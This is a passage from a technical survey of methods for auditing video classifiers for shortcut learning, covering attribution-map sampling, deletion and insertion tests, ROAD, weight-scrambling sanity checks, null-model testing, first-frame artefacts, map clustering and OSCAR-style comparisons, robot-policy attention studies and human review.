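A coarse first level can also miss a brief cue. To keep the computation constant, *LongVideo-R1* uses 256 small frames for the whole video and 32 larger ones for a 16-second segment. In an hour-long video, the small frames are 14 seconds apart, and each has about an eighth as many pixels as a larger one. A watermark shown for one second has about one chance in 14 of appearing in a small frame, and may be illegible if it does. An auditor who used the small frames to choose segments would probably never examine the one with the watermark.

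The search can use a fixed number of evaluations, set in advance, instead of a threshold. *ShapBPT* (2026), another method for images, repeatedly splits the part with the highest total Shapley value, using two evaluations per split, until it reaches that limit. However, opposite effects within a part can cancel. If a segment contains a logo that raises the tennis score by 0.3 and a caption that lowers it by 0.3, its total is zero, and the search may never split it.

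### Sampling short clips

The auditor can also compute ordinary maps for a few short clips from the long video. *Temporal Chain of Thought* (2025), a method for answering questions about long videos, similarly keeps its computation fixed by dividing any video into a set number of segments and sampling a set number of frames from each.

Suppose the auditor divides the hour of tennis into 225 clips of 16 frames and picks ten at random. Hiding one frame at a time takes 17 passes per clip, so the model processes 2,720 frames over 170 passes. Doing the same with the whole hour as a single input takes 3,601 passes and nearly 13 million frames. Ten clips are probably enough to reveal whether the model relies on the court, which is in view most of the time. But a logo that appears in only one clip has a 4.4% chance of being in the sample.

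The maps also explain the model's output on each clip, which may differ from its output on the full video. For example, a model that adds up evidence over time might add 0.001 to the log-odds of "playing tennis" for each frame that shows a club crest on the players' shirts. Starting from even odds, 3,600 frames of the crest would raise the probability to 97%, while 16 frames would raise it only to 50.4%. No short clip would show that the crest matters, and in a map of the whole hour, each frame's score would be too small to notice. Editing the crest out of the whole recording would reveal the model's reliance on it with one extra pass, but the auditor would have to suspect the crest first.

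## Checking that a map reflects the model

An attribution method highlights something in every clip, whether or not the model used it. Several checks can expose a misleading map before anyone interprets it, but each can miss some kinds of error, so none proves that a map is right.

| Check | The map passes if | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Remove or restore the highest-scoring parts | The output changes faster than with control maps | Scores inflated by the map's shape or by the filler |
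| Scramble the model's weights | The map changes almost completely | Errors in maps that do depend on the weights |
| Compute a map for an unrelated label | The two maps differ | Biases that are the same size for every model and clip |
| Compute maps for random noise | No frame or area consistently scores highest | Biases that appear only on real footage |
| Compare with maps made without the model | The map clearly does better | Biases that the control maps don't share |

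### Deletion and insertion curves

The deletion test, which hides the highest-scoring parts first, and the insertion test, which restores them first, both average the model's score for the label over all the steps:

(1/(n + 1)) Σₖ F(xₖ), for k = 0 to n

where xₖ is the clip after k of n steps. An accurate map should get a low average on deletion and a high one on insertion.

Suppose a tennis clip has four parts, and the classifier scores "playing tennis" at 5% when all four are hidden. Revealing the court adds 70 points, the racket 15, the player 5 and the crowd nothing. One map ranks the parts in that order. Another ranks the player first, then the racket, the court and the crowd.

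| Map and test | Start | 1 part | 2 parts | 3 parts | 4 parts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court first, deletion | 95% | 25% | 10% | 5% | 5% | 28% |
| Court first, insertion | 5% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 72% |
| Player first, deletion | 95% | 90% | 75% | 5% | 5% | 54% |
| Player first, insertion | 5% | 10% | 25% | 95% | 95% | 46% |

The first map does better on both tests, even though the second might look more sensible to a person.

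The tests can disagree when evidence repeats. Suppose there are four parts: the two halves of the court, the player and the crowd. Either half of the court is enough for a score of 95%. A map that ranks one half first and the other last gets 77% on insertion, the same as a map that ranks both halves at the top. On deletion, the first map gets 77% and the second gets 41%, so only deletion shows that the first map missed half the court.

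The way parts of a clip are removed can also reverse which version of a method scores better. Trędowicz and colleagues tested READ by replacing patches with the clip's average colour and by leaving their tokens out of the sequence. On both datasets they tried, weakening READ's penalty for contributions that disagree in sign made its ranking of patches within each frame score better when patches were replaced and worse when tokens were left out.

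### Scattered holes and the reliability measure

Deletion can produce clips unlike anything in the training data. In *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution* (2021), Zhenqiang Li and colleagues found that random maps could get better deletion results than Grad-CAM. In one example, they removed the top 20% of pixels according to each map. The random map left small holes all over the frames, and a person could recognise that clip more easily than the one with Grad-CAM's regions removed, but the network gave it a lower score. They concluded that scattered holes can mislead a network even when they cover little of importance.

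Such disturbances lower the network's score on both tests. A lower score makes a map look better on deletion but worse on insertion, so deletion tends to favour scattered maps and insertion compact ones.

To decide which tests to trust, Li's team proposed a reliability measure based on two assumptions. Attribution maps should do better than random maps, and the ranking of attribution methods should be similar from clip to clip. The measure is

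α = Σ wₚ w_q ρ(p,q) / Σ wₚ w_q

with both sums running over all pairs of clips p and q. Here wₚ is the share of methods that beat a random map on clip p, and ρ(p,q) is the rank correlation between the methods' results on the two clips.

Suppose there are five methods and three clips. All five methods beat the random map on clips 1 and 2, but only two do on clip 3, so the weights are 1, 1 and 0.4. If the correlation is 0.9 between clips 1 and 2, 0.2 between 1 and 3, and 0.1 between 2 and 3, then α = (0.9 + 0.08 + 0.04)/1.8 = 0.57. The unweighted average of the three correlations is 0.40.

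The team found deletion much less reliable than insertion by this measure, and used only insertion in the rest of its removal tests. However, the weights cancel out if they are the same for every clip. A test on which four of the five methods always scored worse than the random map would still get a perfect α of 1 if the methods always ranked in the same order. So the measure mainly shows whether a test is consistent, and a biased test can also be consistent.

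The insertion test may favour compact maps. On Something-Something v2, with a 3D convolutional network, Grad-CAM scored 0.54 and integrated gradients scored 0.31, although Grad-CAM's maps changed little over time. Li and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM scored higher because the network relies on large continuous regions, but a test that favours compact maps would give the same result.

### ROAD, and what it doesn't fix

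Researchers can also train a new network on inputs with the same kind of holes, so the holes are no longer unfamiliar. ROAR (remove and retrain) does this with images and measures how far accuracy falls. But the new network isn't the one under audit, and it can learn to use the holes themselves as clues. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) trained a network only on the masks marking which pixels to remove from the small pictures in the CIFAR-10 dataset. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full pictures. A video network could likewise identify tennis from a grey hole in the shape of a tennis court.

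Their alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), fills in the removed pixels so that they are hard to detect. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones, and adds a little noise. If some neighbours are missing too, it solves the equations for all the missing pixels together.

Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods by removing the most relevant pixels first, and again by removing the least relevant first. With a fixed filler for the removed pixels and no retraining, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.01. With ROAD's filler, the correlation rose to 0.58. The rankings also changed little when the researchers retrained the network, so ROAD skips that step. Evaluating one attribution method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 65 minutes with ROAR.

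On video, ROAD still restores some of the evidence it removes, like other realistic fillers. For example, it fills a hole in the middle of a court with the colour of the court around it. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out that the filler depends heavily on the properties of images. The filler also needs some known pixels to work from, so it can fill a whole missing frame only by using other frames, which would often restore a static background.

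ROAD also favors blurry maps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred finished attribution maps, a step that can't add any information about the model. The blurred maps scored better than the originals in 78 of 81 comparisons on ROAD and 76 of 81 on ROAR.

The shape of the removed area can greatly affect accuracy even when a map contains no information. In the same study, a network retrained on bird photographs with half the pixels removed at random was 71.0% accurate. When the removed half was a single randomly placed rectangle, accuracy was only 28.2%. An auditor comparing a coarse Grad-CAM map with a detailed gradient map should therefore blur both to a similar degree and include a random map with the same blur.

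### Scrambling the weights

More basically, the map should depend on what the model learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing an image network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output down, and recomputing the map each time. The weights hold everything the network learned in training, so a map that barely changes when they are randomized can't reflect that learning.

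Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and a version of Grad-CAM that uses it failed, because their maps stayed almost the same no matter how many layers the researchers scrambled.

When Adebayo and colleagues tested integrated gradients, the correlation between the original and new signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as they scrambled the model's top layers, but the outline of a bird remained visible in the heatmap. The method multiplies the gradient by the difference between the picture and the baseline, so the picture's shapes remain visible even when the gradient is random. Bright court lines could stand out in a tennis clip for the same reason. The researchers also found that an edge detector, which uses no model, produced pictures strikingly similar to some attribution maps. An auditor should compare the signed scores numerically as well as looking at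 the heatmaps.

The second test compares the trained network's maps with those of a network trained on randomly shuffled labels. The network with shuffled labels can memorise its training pictures but can't learn any real connection between pictures and labels, so the two networks' maps should differ. Having to train another network makes the test impractical for many audits.

The outcome of the weight test also depends on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing several objects, with different networks trained to label different ones. Guided backpropagation passed the test under these conditions. A similar video test could use clips that show both a court and a player, and compare a classifier trained to recognise courts with one trained to recognise strokes. Experimenters can also plant a shortcut in the training data so that they know what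 the map should show.

Trędowicz and colleagues ran the weight test on VideoMamba, and all four attribution methods passed. On Something-Something v2, the correlations between the maps before and after scrambling had absolute values between 0.01 and 0.06.

They also compared maps for different labels. Maps for the predicted label and the model's second choice had a correlation of 0.71 for Layer-CAM, 0.70 for MambaLRP, 0.45 for READ and 0.32 for integrated gradients. A classifier may use the court as evidence for both tennis and badminton, so a high correlation isn't necessarily an error. Labels chosen at random make a clearer test. With these, the correlations for READ and MambaLRP were within 0.14 of zero, but Layer-CAM's were between 0.70 and 0.77. Much of a Layer-CAM map is therefore the same whatever the label, which makes it weak evidence of why the model chose one label over another.

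### Testing against explicit alternatives

An auditor who tests all 400 classes of Kinetics-400 at the usual 5% level, without correcting for the number of tests, can expect about 20 false alarms from a classifier with no shortcuts. The same problem arose in 2009, when researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Some brain regions seemed to respond, because the researchers had tested many locations without a correction and some gave positive results by chance.

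*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that explanations of neural networks are statistical estimates, and that researchers should test them against explicit alternatives. The auditor first chooses a measure of how well an explanation fits, such as the correlation between a map's scores and the effects of removing each part. The next step is to compute the same measure for B null models, which are altered versions of the model that lack whatever the explanation is supposed to describe. The p-value is

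p = (1 + number of null models that fit at least as well) / (B + 1)

Suppose the tennis map has a correlation of 0.6 with the removal effects. If one of 20 scrambled classifiers reaches at least 0.6, p is 2/21, or about 0.10. If none does, p is 1/21, or 0.048, the lowest value possible with 20 scrambled classifiers.

The choice of alternative can change the conclusion. In one of the paper's experiments, simple classifiers labeled film reviews as positive or negative using the internal features of BERT, a language model. Features from every layer gave much better results than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the features of 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

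The paper calls correcting for such false findings a low bar. A tennis map that beats those from scrambled classifiers may show that the classifier learned something, but the auditor wants to know whether it learned to rely on the court or the stroke. A more useful null model would be a second classifier, trained on clips in which courts are equally common with and without tennis. If its maps highlight the court just as strongly, a highlighted court is poor evidence of a shortcut. Where retraining would take too much compute, the paper's alternatives include scrambling only one block of layers or using a checkpoint from earlier in training.

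Sometimes several explanations fit equally well, for example when the court and the stroke are each enough for the classifier to predict tennis. The paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits. It doesn't apply these requirements to exploratory work, so an auditor can still use an untested map to decide what to edit.

### Maps made without the model

Control maps that don't depend on the model are an alternative that requires much less compute. Trędowicz and colleagues used two, one with random scores and one that always gives the highest scores to the centre of the frame. The table shows the insertion result minus the deletion result for patches within each frame, on VideoMamba-S.

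| Map | Something-Something v2 | Kinetics-400 | COIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.031 | −0.029 | −0.032 |
| Centre | 0.101 | 0.053 | 0.009 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.281 | 0.241 | 0.209 |

The centre map uses no information about the model, yet it beats the random map on all three datasets. People usually film the action near the middle of the frame, and the centre map has the compact shape that removal tests can favour. Beating a random map is therefore not enough to show that an attribution map reflects the model.

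The centre map is even harder to beat when the test is whether a map's highest score falls on a hand or object. On Something-Something v2, the centre map scored 70%, integrated gradients matched it, and Layer-CAM scored 66%. These results are therefore no evidence that either method located what the model used.

### The peak at the first frame

Trędowicz and colleagues also counted how often the temporal profile peaked at the first frame in 300 clips from each dataset. These results are for VideoMamba-S. The chance figures assume that peaks are equally likely at every frame.

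| Dataset | Chance | Layer-CAM | MambaLRP | Integrated gradients | READ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-400 | 6.2% | 86.7% | 67.0% | 14.7% | 28.0% |
| Something-Something v2 | 6.2% | 89.3% | 35.7% | 10.7% | 6.7% |
| COIN | 3.1% | 71.7% | 12.7% | 9.0% | 3.7% |

Across all three sizes of VideoMamba, the three older methods favoured the first frame on every dataset, while READ did so only on Kinetics-400. An auditor who saw only the Layer-CAM maps might conclude that the classifier had learned a shortcut from opening frames, such as a title card or a wide shot of the court.

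The order in which the model processes the frames can produce this peak without any such shortcut. VideoMamba's backward run reaches the first frame last, just before the classification token, so that frame's contribution to the hidden state has the least time to fade. Suppose all the frames are identical, each adds the same amount to the state, and 80% of the existing state remains after each step. At the end of the backward run over a 16-frame clip, the first frame's contribution is about 28 times the last frame's.

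A method that measures the size of these contributions therefore tends to score the first frame higher. READ is less affected because it gives contributions for and against the label opposite signs. Both kinds are larger near the first frame, so they can cancel.

To isolate the effect, Trędowicz and colleagues computed maps for 40 clips of pure random noise, which contain no title card or court. On the Something-Something v2 model, the correlation between a frame's score and its position was −0.72 for MambaLRP, so scores tended to fall from the first frame to the last. For READ it was 0.07, close to the 0.04 for random maps. On the Kinetics-400 model, it was −0.51 for MambaLRP, −0.50 for Layer-CAM and −0.29 for READ. READ's remaining bias towards the first frame is therefore probably at least partly an artefact too.

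The slope also depends on details of the attribution method. Changing how READ relates the hidden state to the label moved its correlation on the Something-Something v2 model from 0.07 to −0.30, even though the model and the noise clips stayed the same.

Noise clips can't rule out that the model itself gives extra weight to whatever comes first, because the fading happens inside the model. Editing real clips can help separate the possible causes.

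| Cause of the peak | After moving the opening frame to the middle | After replacing the frame in first position |
|---|---|---|
| Artefact of the map | The peak stays in first position | The output changes no more than for other positions |
| A cue in the opening frame, such as a title card | The peak moves with the frame | The output changes if the replaced frame contained the cue |
| Extra weight on the first position | The peak stays in first position | The output changes more than for other positions, whatever the frame shows |

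The replacement test is the stronger of the two because it doesn't depend on the map. Like occlusion, it works best on clips with little repetition.

Ordinary removal tests may not reveal the artefact. On Kinetics-400, MambaLRP's ranking of whole frames scored almost as well as READ's, even though it peaked at the first frame more than twice as often. Comparison with COIN's step annotations shows a clearer problem with Layer-CAM, whose highest-scoring frame fell inside the annotated step in 17.7% of clips, compared with 44.3% for a randomly chosen frame. The annotations mark when a person would see the step, and the classifier may have used other frames, but a method that does so much worse than chance needs checking before anyone treats its peaks as evidence of a shortcut.

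## Combining many maps to find a recurring shortcut

A map that highlights the court in one tennis clip doesn't show whether the classifier relies on the court in nearly every clip or in one out of a hundred. A few maps that look right don't rule out a shortcut either, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out. Suppose the classifier uses a sponsor's logo that appears in 2% of tennis clips. An auditor who looks at 50 maps has a 36% chance of seeing no clip with the logo. To find a recurring shortcut, the auditor needs maps for hundreds or thousands of clips and a way to combine them.

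### Averaging temporal profiles

The simplest way is to take an average. Anders, Montavon and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Patch-Based Learning by Explaining Predictions*, did this for C3D, which had learned to recognise 487 sports from Sports-1M, a collection of about a million YouTube videos. The network took 16 consecutive frames at a time. They computed maps for 1,000 test videos with deep Taylor decomposition, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation. If Rₜ is the total relevance in frame t, that frame's share is

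Pₜ = Rₜ / Σₜ Rₜ

Averaged over the 1,000 videos, these shares formed a U shape, with the most relevance in the first and last frames. Anders and colleagues call this the border effect. To measure it, they fitted the curve Bt² + Ct + D, where a positive B means the ends are higher than the middle, and found that B was 0.0010. On the fitted curve, the first and last frames each get roughly 9% of the relevance and the middle frames about 4% each, compared with 6.25% if all frames had equal shares.

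A peak at the edge of a clip can be an artefact, like the first-frame peak in VideoMamba's maps. Anders and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on an untrained C3D. In that network, the ends of the clip got less relevance than the middle (B = −0.0005), because the middle frames have more connections to the output. So the architecture alone doesn't explain the border effect. The effect also appeared in the trained network under sensitivity analysis, which scores each pixel by its squared gradient (B = 0.0018). But neither check involved removing frames, so they don't show how much the predictions depended on the outer frames.

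Anders and colleagues suggest that the clips were too short, and that the network compensated by relying on the frames closest to the missing context. To test this, they varied the step between frames from 1/16 (16 copies of one frame) to 32, without retraining the network. The border effect weakened as the step grew, as their explanation predicts. But it was strong at the smallest steps, where the inner frames show everything the outer ones do. In those clips, at least, the effect must come from a frame's position rather than its content.

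The step also affected accuracy. With a step of 1, as in training, the correct label was among the network's top five predictions for 60% of videos. A step of 2, the best of the ten sizes tested, raised this by about one percentage point. At larger steps, accuracy fell again while the border effect kept weakening, so a weaker border effect doesn't by itself mean a better classifier.

They also describe a lookahead effect, in which later frames get more relevance than earlier ones, but the two attribution methods gave opposite trends. A straight line fitted to the average relevance profile rose by 0.0007 per frame with deep Taylor decomposition but fell by 0.0012 with sensitivity analysis. From the first frame to the last, that is a rise of about one percentage point or a fall of nearly two.

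Anders and colleagues suspected that the effect came from title screens, which it makes sense for a network to ignore. The effect was strongest in clips that started within the first 16 frames of a video, and low and steady after that, which supports their explanation, but they didn't edit the opening frames to confirm it. Averaging 1,000 maps reduces the random variation between clips but doesn't remove an error that all the maps share.

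Fan and colleagues later found a similar pattern in networks trained on Kinetics-400, where the first and last frames contributed most. In networks of the same design trained on Something-Something v2, the middle frames contributed most, so the pattern depends on the training data as well as the architecture. Their 8 to 32 frames were spread over the whole video, leaving little context outside the clip, so the border effect on Kinetics-400 may have a different cause.

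### Grouping similar maps

Averaging the maps can reveal a preference for certain positions, but it mixes different strategies. If a classifier relies on the court in most clips and on a logo in a few, the logo will hardly show in the average. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues proposed sorting the maps into groups instead. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unintended cues.

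Their method, SpRAy, computes a relevance map for each input and shrinks all the maps to the same small size. It then measures how similar each pair is, typically with

s(i,j) = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

where hᵢ and hⱼ are two maps written as lists of numbers and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Spectral clustering uses these similarities to divide the maps into groups. To choose the number of groups, SpRAy computes the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the similarities. If the maps form four well-separated groups, four eigenvalues are close to zero and the fifth is clearly larger.

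The auditor then looks at a few examples from each group. A small group of tennis clips whose maps all highlight the same corner would be worth checking for a logo. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) added a score for how cleanly each class's maps separate into groups, so an auditor with 400 classes can decide which to check first. A high score doesn't prove there is a shortcut, since serves and forehands might also form separate groups.

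Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, object that SpRAy groups maps by position rather than meaning. A watermark that appears in different corners would produce several groups instead of one. By the formula, two maps that each highlight a different single patch are equally far apart whether the patches are neighbours or in opposite corners. Shrinking the maps helps only when the patches are close together. Video makes the problem worse because the same stroke also gives a different map if it occurs a second later.

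### Adding up scores by object

Hinns and Martens instead combine the scores by object. A segmentation model outlines and names the parts of each image, such as "eyes" or "watermark", and their method averages the attribution inside each outline. It then ranks the parts within each image and combines the results for parts with the same name, wherever they appear. They call the result a segment attribution table.

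They tested it on a classifier that tells horses from zebras, adding a watermark to a random corner of some of the zebra training pictures. The tables clearly showed the watermark's influence once 15% of the zebra pictures had one, while accuracy changed little until more than 25% had one. At that point, adding watermarks to the test pictures changed accuracy by only 3.6 points, but the watermark already had an average rank of about 2.3 among the 12 parts. The tables can therefore reveal a shortcut before it hurts accuracy much.

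But the test was easier than a real audit, because Hinns and Martens had put "watermark" on the list of parts to look for. An auditor who doesn't suspect a logo may not prompt the segmentation model to find one. The results also depend on how often the segmentation model detects each part. One version of the table ranks undetected parts last, which can give a low rank to a cue that appears in only a few images.

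Averaging within each outline also favours small parts. Suppose a court covers 100 patches with an average score of 0.5, and a racket covers two patches with an average of 5. The racket ranks first by average, although its total is 10 and the court's is 50. The tables also include totals, and an auditor should compare them with the averages.

Hinns and Martens also tried the method on still pictures of actions that nearly always appear in one setting, such as climbing on a rock wall. They compared a classifier trained on these pictures with a less biased one trained on some pictures from other settings as well. Across three actions, the person mattered more to the less biased classifier, and rock, water and sea generally mattered less. But the person ranked first in only one of the six tables.

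### Testing a suspected cue across a dataset

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduced OSCAR, a method for auditing a model when the auditor already suspects a cue. OSCAR compares the model with two reference models, one trained on the same task with data in which the cue no longer predicts the label, and the other trained to detect the cue itself.

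OSCAR divides every image into the same blocks, ranks the blocks by their average attribution, and takes each block's median rank over the whole dataset. For tennis, the three rankings might look like this:

| Region | Audited classifier | Balanced classifier | Court detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Racket | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Court | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Crowd | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The audited classifier's ranking has a correlation of only 0.4 with the court detector's. But the audited classifier should also use some of the same regions as the balanced one. OSCAR accounts for this with a partial correlation, which removes what the balanced ranking predicts from the other two rankings and correlates what remains. In this example it is 0.87, which suggests that where the audited classifier's ranking differs from the balanced one's, it shifts toward the court detector's.

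Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on photographs of faces, chest X-rays and three-dimensional brain scans. In the training data for the face classifier, nearly all the blond people were women and nearly all the others were men, with 50 exceptions in 10,000 pictures. For a ResNet50 network, the partial correlation with a gender classifier was about 0.96. This correlation fell as the researchers added exceptions, and eventually became negative. For the X-rays, where the label was fluid around the lungs and the suspected cue was the patient's sex, the correlation fell towards zero.

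These changes are better evidence than the high correlations. OSCAR calculates its p-values by shuffling the blocks, which treats neighbouring blocks as independent. But a ResNet50's Grad-CAM map usually has only seven by seven scores, stretched over more blocks than that, so neighbouring blocks tend to have similar ranks and the p-values are probably too small.

OSCAR also distinguishes networks that rely on a cue from those that only encode it better than a probe does. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts the cue from a network's internal features. Probes detected gender almost equally well in the biased network (AUC 0.982) and the balanced one (AUC 0.972), although the biased network was far less accurate on its worst group.

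The researchers then weakened the network's features in the regions that OSCAR associated with gender and strengthened them in the regions it associated with hair colour. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. It reached only 21.1% when they made the same changes in the wrong places, so the location mattered for this network. On X-rays, the same procedure raised worst-group accuracy by four points for one network and lowered it by one point for another, perhaps because the relevant regions vary from patient to patient.

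OSCAR produces one map for the whole dataset, so it can miss a shortcut that applies to only some of the images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, August 2026), from the same team, addresses this by making the three-way comparison separately for each image. The method produces one map of regions linked to the suspected cue and one of regions linked to the task, then sorts the pairs of maps into groups, usually eight. An image can belong partly to several groups.

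The researchers tested this on five image datasets. In one group of faces, nine of the ten most typical pictures showed men, eight showed blond people, and the network got nine wrong. The groups also helped find errors in new images. The researchers measured each group's error rate on half the test images, then used those rates to rank the other half by predicted risk. The riskiest 20% of images contained well over 20% of the errors.

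The maps can be misread, though, because a region counts towards the shortcut score if both models rank it higher than expected or both rank it lower. In the tennis example, the court contributes 64% of the partial correlation and the racket 26%. The racket contributes because both the audited classifier and the court detector rank it lower than the balanced ranking predicts. An auditor who didn't know this might conclude that the racket was part of the shortcut.

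Masking also gave mixed results. With a ResNet50 trained to tell land birds from water birds, covering the task regions lowered accuracy by 26.5 points, compared with 8.7 for random regions. Covering the supposed shortcut regions raised accuracy by 1.3 points but slightly widened the gap between the best and worst groups. On tissue images from different hospitals, covering the supposed shortcut regions widened the gap by 9.7 points. The shortcut there may involve staining or scanner quality, which affect the whole image and so can't be masked.

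### Following regions through a video

None of these studies tested its method on a video classifier. OSCAR and the grouping method compare blocks at fixed positions, which works for cropped faces and aligned brain scans, and might also work for footage from a fixed camera. In ordinary tennis videos, though, the same block can cover the net in one clip and a spectator in the next.

Segment tables would adapt more easily because they match regions by name. The auditor would have to track each region through the clip and divide its total attribution by the number of patches it covered across all frames. If the tracker lost the racket behind the player, the total would omit some of the racket's attribution.

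*Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery* (Kowal, Dave and colleagues, 2024) takes a different approach that needs no names or fixed positions. Its method, VTCD, searches for concepts, which are recurring patterns in a network's internal features. VTCD first divides each video into tubelets, which are connected regions with similar features. Unlike ViViT's tubelets, which are regular blocks, these can have any shape and follow an object as it moves. VTCD then groups tubelets with similar features from different videos. One group might contain hands, for example, wherever and whenever they appear.

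To find out which concepts matter, hiding one at a time isn't enough, because transformers can often make up for the loss. VTCD instead hides many random sets of concepts across all layers and gives concept i the score

sᵢ = (1/K) Σ [D(original) − D(with set k hidden)]

where the sum runs over those of the K sets that contain concept i, and D measures performance, such as accuracy on one class. With thousands of sets, the effects of the other concepts should mostly average out.

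Kowal and colleagues applied this to VideoMAE, a video transformer trained on Something-Something v2. For "dropping something into something", the most important concept covered the object until someone dropped it, then both the object and its container. The second covered the container, and the third covered a fixed area of the frame regardless of what happened there. The most important concept looks like evidence of the action, though a person has to make that judgment.

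Removing the most important concepts first gave an average accuracy of 0.094 (lower is better), compared with 0.240 for an older approach that cut regions from the video at random and hid one concept at a time. Using random regions with the new scoring gave 0.157, so the new way of choosing regions and the new scoring both helped.

They also used the scores to choose which attention heads to remove. For six classes that involve spilling, removing the least important third raised accuracy from 37.1% to 41.4%. Some of the removed heads may have supported other classes, so accuracy on those could well have fallen.

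An auditor could use VTCD to check whether a court concept matters more than a stroke concept, although Kowal and colleagues didn't use it to look for shortcuts. They used 30 randomly chosen videos for each analysis, which is enough to find a court but not a rare cue.

They also matched concepts between four models by how much the regions overlapped, and found 40 concepts that all four shared. Comparing an audited model with a balanced one in the same way could do for video what OSCAR does for aligned pictures, without needing fixed blocks.

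### Scoring attention against expert masks

If people mark the regions that a model ought to use, an auditor can reduce thousands of maps to a single score for how much they overlap those regions. Sun, Zhuang and colleagues did this for robot policies in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026). These policies are models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. After training on a narrow set of demonstrations, they may rely on the background or nearby objects.

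The researchers trained the policy π0.5 on eight simulated tasks, such as making coffee and stacking blocks. They then recorded ten runs of each task in familiar scenes and ten with irrelevant objects on the table, and an expert marked the task-relevant regions in every recording. Soft-IoU measures how much the policy's attention overlaps the marked regions, from 0 to 1. Earth mover's distance measures how far the attention would have to move to match them, so lower is better.

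They also trained a second version of the policy with an added penalty

‖attention / Σ attention − mask / Σ mask‖²

which grows as the attention departs from the mask. A separate network, trained on masks made by people, supplied the masks for this training. The table compares the two versions, with success rates averaged over the eight tasks.

| Training | Scene | Soft-IoU | Earth mover's distance | Success |
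|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Familiar | 0.170 | 4.389 | 83% |
| Ordinary | Extra objects | 0.159 | 4.086 | 41% |
| With mask penalty | Familiar | 0.934 | 0.035 | 88% |
| With mask penalty | Extra objects | 0.916 | 0.038 | 71% |

The overlap scores alone are a poor measure of whether the policy uses better evidence. The penalty trains attention to match the same kind of masks that the scores use, so a high overlap mainly shows that the training worked as designed. Overlap also didn't predict failure in the ordinary policy. When the researchers added objects, its success rate halved, but its Soft-IoU barely changed and its earth mover's distance slightly improved.

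The success rates are much better evidence than the attention maps. On a real robot, with five tasks and 30 attempts per setting, the penalty raised average success with distracting objects present from 27% to 53%, so the policy had become less sensitive to irrelevant objects.

Changing attention doesn't always change behaviour, however. In *When Listening Becomes Easier* (October 2026), Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues trained policies on two tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle. The angle predicted the task, so a policy could ignore the instruction. They then swapped the angles and measured what they call the shortcut rate, which is how often the robot attempted the task that matched the angle instead of the instruction. It was 99% for the policy π0 and 100% for π0.5.

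One remedy the researchers tried was to penalise attention from the policy's action tokens to the image. To check its effect, they compared how much the policy's internal action features shifted when the instruction changed and when the camera angle changed. The instruction's share rose above 90% in every policy they tested. By that measure the policies were following the instruction, but the shortcut rate was still 68% for π0 and 79% for π0.5. The penalty worked much better on a smaller policy, SmolVLA, whose success rate with swapped angles rose from 10% to 67%.

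A second remedy, task scrubbing, trains the visual features so that a classifier can't easily predict the task from them. It reduced π0's shortcut rate from 99% to 0% and raised its success rate with swapped angles from 0% to 48%. It failed in one of three training runs with π0.5. New classifiers could still identify the task from the visual features after training, so the cue remained even in policies that had stopped following it.

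Gerigk and colleagues also devised an internal measure that did track behaviour. They give a policy a swapped combination and check whether its action features are closer to those for the instructed task or for the task that matches the camera angle. Across 21 combinations of policy and camera angle, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the shortcut rate. It needs only the first frame of each recording, so an auditor could use it to decide which policies to test on a robot first.

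## What human reviewers detect and miss

Automatic summaries can reduce thousands of maps to a few groups or rankings, but a person still has to judge whether a highlighted region is a shortcut. The best evidence on how well people do this comes from experiments on still images where researchers planted a shortcut in the training data. Nobody appears to have published an equivalent study with human reviewers on video.

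### Planted cues in X-rays and dog photographs

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues added three cues to pictures: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background. The pictures were hand X-rays labelled by stage of bone development, knee X-rays labelled by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. Each cue accompanied only one class. For example, the tag appeared on the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

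The researchers confirmed that a network relied on a cue by adding the cue to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes and counting how many it then assigned to the cue's class. They treated a network as flawed if more than 85% switched, and as clean if fewer than 10% did for every cue and class. So they knew which networks were flawed before they computed any maps.

They then measured how similar pairs of maps were, using an index that is close to 0 for unrelated pictures and 1 for identical ones. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. They made three comparisons:

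- **Known cue.** The flawed network's map of a picture with the cue, against a mask that marks only the cue. A high score means the map finds the cue.
- **Unknown cue.** The flawed network's map against the clean network's, on a picture without the cue. A high score means a reviewer who sees only ordinary pictures has nothing to notice.
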